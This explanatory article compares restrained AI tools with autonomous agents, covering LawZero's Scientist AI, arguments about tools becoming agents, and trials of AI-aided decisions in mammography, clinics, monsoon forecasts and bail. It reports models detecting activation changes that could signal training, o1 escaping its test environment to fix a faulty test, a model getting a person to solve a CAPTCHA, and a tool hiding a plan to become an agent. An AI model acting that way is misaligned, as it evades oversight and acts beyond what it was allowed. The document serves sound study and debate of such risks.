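In an experiment published by LawZero, Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues altered the activations of existing language models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They set some activations to zero or added random noise at one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes set activations to zero during training, so a model might be able to use such changes to tell that it is in training. That would matter for any safety argument that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and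 in use, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

According to TRT World, Bengio planned when he launched LawZero to demonstrate the method with open-source models first, and then to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for researchers, computing and an office in Berlin. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable book excerpt from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

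## What is gained and lost by not building agents

Developers can restrain a system without making it only a predictor. Suppose an umbrella shop wants help buying its stock. The table lists five degrees of restraint, from strictest to loosest, and compares each with the one below it.

| Degree of restraint | What the system does | What the shop gives up | Which risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Estimates that the shop will sell 400 umbrellas next month | Help with finding and ranking options | The system ranks options by the wrong standard |
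| Recommendation | Recommends ordering 450 from one supplier | Having the order placed automatically | Someone misuses the system's access to the shop's accounts |
| Action after approval | Prepares the order and payment, and sends them once the owner agrees | Speed and the owner's time | Mistakes that the owner would catch |
| Narrow agent | Orders umbrellas from three approved suppliers, spending up to $500 a week | Help when something unplanned happens | Losses beyond the set limits |
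| Full autonomy | Does all the buying, and writes and runs new programs when it needs them | Nothing | None |

A fully autonomous agent would help the shop most if all three suppliers closed, because it could look for a fourth, while the narrow agent could only report that it was stuck. But if the narrow agent malfunctions or a thief takes control of it, the shop loses at most $500 a week, as long as the limits hold. Requiring the owner's approval could also prevent much of that loss, but it takes up the owner's attention, and the delay matters more as the system gets faster.

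The owner makes the decision both with a system that only recommends orders and with one that sends them after the owner approves. But only the system that sends orders needs the shop's passwords, and an attacker who gets around the approval check can use them.

### The case against full autonomy alone

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sort systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. They object only to the highest level, where the model writes new code and the program runs it. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides what to do next and when to stop.

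These levels measure something slightly different from the degrees of restraint above, since a model that plans many steps can still need a person's approval for each one. But Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at new code for a practical reason. At the lower levels, developers control all the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that developers did not foresee.

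Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so a strict reading would rule out a large and popular class of products. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". They might therefore accept a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment, though its safety would depend on how well the environment confines it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, product pages and news articles to list 14 values and assess how greater autonomy would affect each. It concludes that greater autonomy increases the risk for nine of them, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and could increase both benefits and risks for the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability). For example, an agent with access to someone's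 calendar, contacts and messages can do more for that person, but a breach then exposes more of their information.

Autonomy can make a system's inaccuracy more harmful. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A person who checked the work after every ten steps would find an error in about one batch in ten, and could correct it before the agent built on it.

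The 14 judgements are reasoned opinions, not measurements of harm, and counting them does not show how much each value matters. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit, but they also say that each higher level of autonomy offers users more kinds of help. Their case is therefore better understood as a claim that the possible harms, which include deaths, outweigh the extra help. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error, and that a fully autonomous AGI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over an AGI.

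In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews hurried to their stations before officers compared several warning systems and found the error. This is a strong example of why people should stay involved in decisions with very high stakes, but the officers could catch the mistake only because they had other warning systems to consult.

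### Narrow agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers three ways to make an agent narrow. Developers can train it on data about one task, restrict it to actions such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and limit it to short plans. An agent without knowledge of hacking or persuasion is much less likely to escape human control, even if it is better than any person at its own task.

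Developers give up some ability by restricting what a system learns, because general models can apply ideas from one field to another. The loss varies by task. Specialised systems have outperformed people at chess and at predicting protein structures. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that the protein system AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the language model GPT-4. But he points out that driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires broad knowledge of the world because a car has to deal safely with unusual events.

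If the umbrella shop's agent runs on a general model that also knows about computer security and persuasion, only its permissions are narrow, and the $500 limit protects the shop only while the scaffold enforces it. An agent trained only on stock and sales would be less able to get around the limit.

Bengio and his co-authors suggest using a general predictor without goals to write training data for narrow agents that leaves out dangerous subjects. The predictor could also serve as the agents' guardrail. They warn that several narrow agents with complementary skills might still collude, and that one might find a way to build a more capable version of itself. They therefore regard a system with no agency at all as the safest kind.

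### Whether advice is safe

A system that only recommends actions can't take them itself, but its designers still have to solve the problem of how it chooses what to recommend. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection to Karnofsky in 2012, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a tool AI and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their behaviour, because both need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a way of finding good plans. He added that the tool AI also has to explain its plan.

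Karnofsky's loop tried every possible action and kept the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is impossible for hard problems, and that even route planners use shortcuts. With a Rubik's Cube, for example, it is easy to count the moves in a proposed solution but very hard to find the shortest one. By his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A system that plans for the real world would likewise report a plan its search happened to find, so the plan would depend on the search method as well as on the user's goal.

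The system also needs a standard for choosing its explanation. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a forum commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will soon die and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which meets the request because it ends the disease without spending any money. If programmers reward accurate beliefs, this answer scores well because it causes the death it predicts. If they reward good outcomes instead, the system may tell the patient something false because believing it leads to a better outcome.

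Both failures arise because the program chooses its explanation for its effect on the reader. A participant in the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* replied that a tool should keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. The program would first calculate the best treatment and then display it in a fixed format, regardless of how the patient might react. But the participant admitted that the more precisely they defined a tool, the less confident they were that nearly all powerful AI systems would be tools.

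Even an honest explanation may be impossible to check. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, its full reason would be a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer. People could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted. Asking the system only for plans that people can understand brings back the problem of rewarding explanations for their effect on people.

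People can sometimes test an answer they don't understand. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and see whether it kills cancer cells in a dish, and a chess player can try a suggested move in a practice game. Tests work best when they are cheap, quick and harmless if they fail. Testing a plan for running a country's economy would be expensive and slow, and a failure would do harm.

### Forecasting consequences instead of searching for plans

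The Scientist AI proposal answers Yudkowsky by removing the search for plans from the predictor, the part of the system that people must trust. The predictor only estimates what a proposed action would cause. Each question has one correct probability, so an ideal predictor never has several acceptable answers from which it could pick the most influential.

In the medical example, a doctor would list three treatments and ask for the chance of recovery with each. The patient would weigh those chances against cost and pain, so the system would not need a measure of what makes a plan good. However, the doctor would have to think of the treatments, and a fourth that nobody has considered might be far better.

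A separate program can propose more options, but a larger search is also more likely to pick an option that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have a typical random error of 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to have about an 82% chance, though it is no better than the others. The overestimate would be much smaller for someone comparing three treatments. The size of the predictor's errors therefore limits how many options people can safely search.

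Forecasting therefore addresses the objection about the standard for good plans more fully than the objection about checking. People still can't check a probability about a plan they don't understand, but they can test the predictor's calibration on other questions, and they don't have to judge whether a persuasive argument is sound.

### Advice that creates an agent

Stuart Armstrong described another way advice could fail in *Tools want to become agents*. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has. For many goals, the best plan would then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. Armstrong added that this plan becomes better as the AI becomes more intelligent.

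This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might include copying the AI's software into another machine, or arranging the work so that people consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends. Armstrong thought that, depending on its programming, an AI might also conceal this part of the plan. But the basic argument does not depend on deception. An honest business adviser might recommend an ordering agent to the umbrella shop because it would save the owner time.

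One commenter objected that a tool AI told to do a limited task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. Someone replied that a system can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still be to turn the system into an agent. Another participant found the scenarios too vague, and expected developers to build powerful tools by gradually improving earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. A defender of the argument agreed that a toy example would be easy to make and that nobody yet knew how far it applied to real systems.

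People can refuse such a plan if they recognise it, or they can use a predictor without ever asking it for plans. But another commenter asked how to stop people from adding a little more agency each time it seems like a good idea. The shop owner might approve every order for a month, then let the system place small orders alone, and later raise the limit. Each change could be sensible given the evidence so far, but together they would turn an adviser into an agent even though nobody had decided to build one.

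### When people stop checking

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen expects people to check a tool AI's answers less as they use and trust it more. Better advice can then lead to worse results. Suppose 10 of a system's first 100 recommendations are wrong and the owner catches nine, so one mistake gets through. After an upgrade, only two in 100 are wrong, but the owner now approves most recommendations without reading them and catches only a quarter of the mistakes. On average, 1.5 mistakes per 100 recommendations now get through.

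These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to test whether people behave this way. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. Branwen cites the American military's drone programme, where he saw signs that operational pressure was leading human controllers to approve actions without scrutiny. This supports reserving human approval for a few important actions, since people who approve hundreds of trivial ones may not read any of them.

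Checking recommendations one at a time can also miss harm they cause together. Branwen notes that navigation apps can make traffic worse when thousands of drivers follow them. Each driver's route may look reasonable, and a driver can't see the combined effect by checking it.

### Competition between developers

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build agents or restrain themselves. The following payoffs are invented, with company A's first in each pair:

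| | B restrains itself | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A builds agents | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B doesn't build agents, A gets 5 by building them and 3 by not building them. If B does build agents, A gets 2 by building them and 1 by not building them. A therefore does better by building agents whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build agents and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had built them.

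Now suppose the government charges a penalty of 3 to any company that builds agents:

| | B restrains itself | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A builds agents | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build agents, A now gets 3 by not building them either, instead of 2 by building them. If B does build them, A gets 1 by holding back instead of −1. Restraint is better in both cases, so both companies choose it and neither incurs the penalty.

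To have this effect, the penalty has to be larger than 2 and apply to both companies. With a penalty of 1.5, a company would still build agents if its rival did not, because it would get 3.5 instead of 3. If only A faces the penalty of 3, A restrains itself and gets 1, while B builds agents and gets 5. A is then worse off than before the penalty existed, which is why companies and governments worry about acting alone.

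*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the competition between companies and between countries in similar terms and concludes that only global coordination can solve it. Bengio and his co-authors hope that a useful system without agency would make agreement easier. In the example, if better advisory systems raised the payoff for restraint by 1, any penalty above 1 would be enough.

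The example leaves out some reasons for restraint, such as the damage a company suffers when its own agents cause an accident. Laboratories did pause some work in 2026. The example also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If agents are safe and very useful, the penalty would benefit both companies but leave the public worse off.

### Proposals to restrict agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, has proposed penalties of this kind. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He wants anyone who develops or operates one to face strict liability, which means paying for the harm it does even if nobody proves they were careless.

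Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can reliably control it. They would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. A self-driving car would not face the additional liability because it is narrow, and neither would a very capable general system that only answers questions. His "Tool AI" is a broader category than Karnofsky's because it includes agents that lack at least one of the three properties.

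Liability deters companies only if they expect to pay it. In the example above, if an agent has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the company must face damages of 30 for its expected penalty to reach 3. A company worth 20 can't pay 30, so its expected loss is only 2, which is too little to make restraint the better choice. Aguirre also wants executives to be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and courts to be able to halt dangerous work before harm occurs. He sees liability as a quick first measure that regulation should later supplement with licences, whose requirements would grow stricter as systems become more capable.

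He would also cap the total computation used to train and run a model, at first at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Few companies make the necessary chips, and the chips could include hardware that stops them from working unless permission is renewed. Aguirre admits that such caps may not last. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for all AI, after five years a developer could do within the cap what would at first have needed almost 100 times the cap.

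The chapter *Engineering the future*, from *Keep The Future Human*, says that "we may lose surprisingly little" by keeping to tools. Researchers could use specialised systems to develop medicines and study physics, although the chapter accepts that cures would take longer. It argues for waiting because people can still build more powerful systems later, but may be unable to undo a disaster caused by rushing. However, some patients will die before the slower cures arrive, so the argument is persuasive only if the risk of disaster is large enough to justify those deaths and if waiting makes the later systems safer.

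Building only tools would still leave some dangers. Aguirre expects capable advisory systems to help people commit fraud, manipulate users and perhaps design chemical weapons. He also expects them to displace many workers, though fewer than agents would. He considers these risks "probably manageable" if the systems do not become much more powerful than those of early 2025.

Aguirre also supports *A Narrow Path*, a stricter proposal that would place all development of the most advanced AI under one international body and prohibit some kinds of system. He thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan. Mitchell and colleagues propose more modest measures, asking developers to label levels of autonomy clearly, build reliable ways for people to override agents, and find methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits.

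### Objections to a tools-only policy

Some critics doubt that developers can keep capable systems as tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a faulty test, and another model that came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. In both cases people had given the model a task and some means of acting, so the examples count more against loosely restricted agents than against a system trained only to estimate probabilities.

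Aguirre accepts part of this objection. He says increasing a system's intelligence, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A law that exempts passive systems would therefore have to deal with customers who add the scaffolding that makes them autonomous.

Other critics fear that a ban on agents would make them more dangerous when they are eventually built. If developers spend years improving forecasters and planners while building no agents, the first agent could use all of these tools from the start. Without such tools, early agents might plan badly and fail in visible ways, which would give people time to learn how to control them. A planning tool that reaches human level would help such an agent more than it would help people, who already plan at that level. Some of these critics conclude that developers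 should build agents sooner and slow down work on planning tools.

This argument assumes that someone will eventually build agents whatever the rules are. If a ban held, the stored-up risk would never be realised. Even if it failed, people might have used the years of delay to develop better safeguards, and strong predictive systems could help them evaluate the first agents. An agent built around a predictor may also be easier to direct than one trained from the start to pursue rewards, because its builders can write its goal into the scaffold in plain language.

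The danger of a sudden jump is greatest under a policy that restricts agents but lets advisory systems improve without limit. Aguirre's caps on computation would reduce this danger because they also apply to advisory systems. But they would also limit the tools that are supposed to make up for the missing agents.

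## Studies of people deciding with machine predictions

Researchers measure what people gain from a prediction by giving it to some of them, withholding it from others and comparing the results. They have done this with radiologists, clinicians, farmers and judges. Most of these trials don't test the machine alone, so they don't show whether it would have done better than both groups.

### Screening for breast cancer

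In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial tested a less time-consuming arrangement, in which an AI program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the program or to the usual double reading. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Under the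 trial's protocol, screening with the program counted as no worse if the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described this result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence that screening with the program caught more cancers is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the program did not increase the rate of false alarms.

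The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, which agrees with the 29% increase that Lund University reports. This increase alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if interval cancers had not fallen. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a more advanced stage, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the program mostly found harmless ones.

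According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The program also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. For a health service short of radiologists, this may matter more than the extra detection, because the radiologists can spend the time saved on other patients.

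### A second opinion during clinic visits

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and one year of supervised practice. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit, but the officer makes every decision. The officer sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell that they may open, or a red warning that they must read before continuing.

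In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Some of the researchers were employees of Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

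The physicians judged written records, and a tool that points out gaps in the notes will improve the notes whether or not it improves the care. A stricter test has to track what happens to the patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penda's clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool. Experts judged which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

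The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The clinics had contributed very different numbers of patients to each group. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Umoja 1 had 310 and 723. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is the better one, but its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues put the likely effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

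The tool again improved the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. But the officers with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly or avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the 4 cents the model cost to run.

The result was modest partly because few patients could have benefited. Treatment failed for only 2% of patients in each group, and Penda already had regular audits and feedback for its staff. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a problem in a child she would have sent home on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases can matter greatly to a family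 but be too rare for a trial of this size to detect.

### Forecasts before the monsoon

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to choose their crops and prepare their land before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An earlier monsoon gives them a longer and usually better season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested a statistical forecast of the monsoon's arrival, made about 40 days ahead. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast and 100 to get nothing, with about five households taking part in each. They offered another 50 villages insurance that paid out if the monsoon came late.

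The forecast gave a likely start between 11 and 19 June, which is about average. The farmers also learned that the method had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years. Afterwards, farmers in the forecast villages held beliefs that were 26% closer to the actual date than farmers in the comparison villages did.

The same forecast was good news to some farmers and bad news to others. Before collecting the results, Burlig and colleagues planned to divide the farmers by what they had expected. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon should plant more after hearing that it would come sooner, and those who had expected an early one should plant less. This is roughly what happened:

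| Farmer's earlier expectation | Change in land planted | Change in farm investment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | −0.08 |
| Average monsoon | None detected | None detected |
| Late monsoon | +21% | +0.31 |

The fall in investment in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last rows almost certainly isn't. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who had expected a late monsoon also became 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. A researcher who looked only at average investment across all farmers could have missed much of the effect, because the increases and decreases partly cancel out.

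The evidence that the farmers ended up better off is weaker. Households in forecast villages consumed 7% more food per person, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, but both results only just reached statistical significance. Floods in July disrupted the link between what farmers invested and what they earned. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who had expected a late monsoon earned about $493 more with the forecast, and those who had expected an early one earned about $341 less, but both estimates are imprecise. The lower profit doesn't prove that the forecast harmed the second group, since farmers who planted less may have avoided a risk or used the money elsewhere, but it is hardly evidence that they benefited.

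For comparison, Burlig and colleagues cite a large irrigation scheme that raised welfare by 0.11 standard deviations. Irrigation protects a crop even without a rain forecast, but it costs far more than a message. Their forecast trial covered only one season, in which the forecast was correct, so they could not measure how much farmers would lose by trusting a wrong one.

### Risk scores at bail hearings

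After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person must post cash bail or may go free on a signed promise to return. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, studied about 1,900 such cases. In roughly half of them, chosen by case number, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime.

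The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Imai and colleagues report only suggestive evidence that the scores led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

It is harder to determine whether the scores made decisions more accurate, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike, so on average each contains the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. Suppose that, out of every 100 cases, the judge releases 63 such people without the scores and 60 with them. With the scores, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on three more people, though nobody can identify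 which three. Harmful releases are simpler to compare, because the records show which released people committed crimes.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. They could calculate only upper and lower limits on the accuracy of an algorithm deciding alone, but those limits were enough to conclude that it would have done worse than the judge. The judge also had information that the scores left out, such as the police account of the arrest, which may explain why the scores added so little.

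### Whether a person and a machine together beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

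The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI system did better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between given options, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text, showed signs of a gain.

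The arithmetic shows why knowing when to trust the machine matters so much. Let *c* be the share of cases where the person and the machine would each be right alone, *a* the share where only the machine would be right, and *b* the share where only the person would be. If the person accepts the machine's correct answer in a fraction *f* of the second group and keeps their own correct answer in a fraction *k* of the third,

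accuracy together = *c* + *af* + *bk*.

The machine alone has an accuracy of *c* + *a*, so the pair does better only if *bk* is greater than *a*(1 − *f*).

Suppose the person and the machine are both right in 60% of cases, only the machine is right in 25%, and only the person is right in 10%. The machine alone is right in 85% of cases and the person alone in 70%. If the person accepts the machine's advice in 80% of disagreements, whether or not it is correct, they get 60 + 20 + 2 = 82% right. That is 12 points better than the person alone but 3 points worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine while still accepting 80% of its correct advice, the person would have to keep their own answer in more than half of the cases where only they were right.

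In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored about the same as those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The cases were already written up, however, so GPT-4 did not have to question or examine a patient.

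Neither MASAI nor the trial at Penda had a group in which the AI system decided alone, so these newer trials can't confirm or overturn the general finding. They do show that it matters how people and the system work together. In most of the earlier experiments, a person looked at the machine's answer and then made the final choice. In MASAI, the program also determined which cases needed a second radiologist, so radiologists spent less time on cases where they were likely to add little.

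The bail cases do not fit the pattern of the earlier experiments. The judge was better than the algorithm, so Vaccaro and colleagues would expect a gain from combining them, but there was none. An adviser that is less accurate overall helps only if it is right in some cases where the person is wrong and the person can recognise those cases.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry began sending farmers forecasts that draw on AI weather models. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they built the system. The forecasts, which reached 38 million farmers in 13 states, gave the probability that the rains would begin in each of the next four weeks. The developers chose probabilities because these farmers, like the fruit growers, differ in how much risk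 they can take.

The developers also had to work out what farmers already knew. A simple forecast based on past dates ignores that a farmer can see whether the rains have started. In one region, the historical dates gave a 9% chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. Given that they had not started by then, the chance was 42%. A forecast that beats the simple one but not the one updated for the lack of rain looks skilful in a test, although it gives farmers worse information than they could work out for themselves.

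The AI models alone failed this test for forecasts more than a week ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two of them with the updated historical probabilities in a statistical model. From 2000 to 2024, the combined forecasts' error for the coming week was about 15% smaller than that of the updated probabilities alone. The combined forecasts were still slightly better four weeks ahead. In 2025 the monsoon reached the Indian mainland eight days early and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The combined forecasts performed about as well that year as in a typical one.

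Some forecasts arrived too late to be useful. The programme sent forecasts for 28 areas, each about 200 kilometres across. In seven, the rains had started before the first forecast went out, by the definition the developers thought most relevant to farming. Five others received a single forecast one to three days after the rains had started. Amir Jina, one of the researchers behind the trial in Telangana, explains in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that by then it can be too late to change crops or plant more land. Aitken and colleagues leave these late forecasts out of their measures of accuracy, so the measures don't show how many farmers could use the forecasts.

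India's Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers had adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. This is encouraging, although some of them might have made the same changes without the forecasts. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in an earlier round of text messages, 90% of surveyed farmers found the information useful for planting decisions. Far fewer reported changing their plans in 2025, so farmers are probably more likely to call a forecast useful than to act on it, although the two surveys covered different programmes.

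Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than profits. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed after a warning will earn less if the drought doesn't come, even if buying it was sensible. A researcher who sees only one season's weather can't tell whether the decision was bad or the farmer was unlucky. But the test doesn't measure how much farmers gained, and it works only if they understood the forecast correctly, because a misleading message also changes decisions. In March 2026, Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reported that the government planned to build the piloted method into a national forecasting system for the 2026 season.

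### Accurate warnings about dropouts

Schools in Wisconsin have used the state's Dropout Early Warning System since about 2012. The system uses records such as attendance and test scores to estimate how likely each pupil is to graduate on time, and labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's use in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

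The system ranked pupils by risk well. To see whether its warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above the cut-off for a higher-risk label with pupils just below it. These pupils are nearly alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the label. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that they had no effect.

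They also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. In Wisconsin, a pupil's risk of dropping out depends heavily on their school and district. They argue that sending help to pupils in the schools and districts with the highest dropout rates would target it about as well as scoring every pupil. Even the best possible predictor would then add little, because officials could already see which schools and districts those were.

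### Where advice fails

Advice can fail because the prediction is wrong, because the person ignores or over-trusts it, or because no useful action is available. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have an illness that its staff would miss. A program warns about 80 of them, the staff act on 60% of these warnings, and the treatment helps a quarter of the patients who get it. The program then helps 80 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 12 of the 100 patients.

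| Improvement | People helped |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| The program finds all 100 patients | 15 |
| The staff act on every correct warning | 20 |
| The treatment helps half of those who get it | 24 |

In this clinic, a perfect predictor would be the least useful improvement. An agent that treated everyone the program flagged would also help 20 people, because no warning would be ignored. But it would also treat everyone flagged by mistake, and it would not find missed cases or make a weak treatment more effective.

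Clinical officers at Penda often ignored at least part of the tool's advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of its red warnings, and the experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases, far more than the 23% in which officers rejected the advice outright, so they must also have faulted many of the partial responses. The experts called 4% of the warnings unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so an officer who obeyed every warning would sometimes have done the wrong thing.

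How a tool presents its advice affects how much of it people use. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then made the tool run automatically, but clinicians stopped paying attention when they saw too many red warnings, so its staff made the model more lenient about gaps in a patient's history. Timing also mattered, because if the advice came as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often explained the treatment already and found it awkward to change it. Penda preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer because their answers would have come too late.

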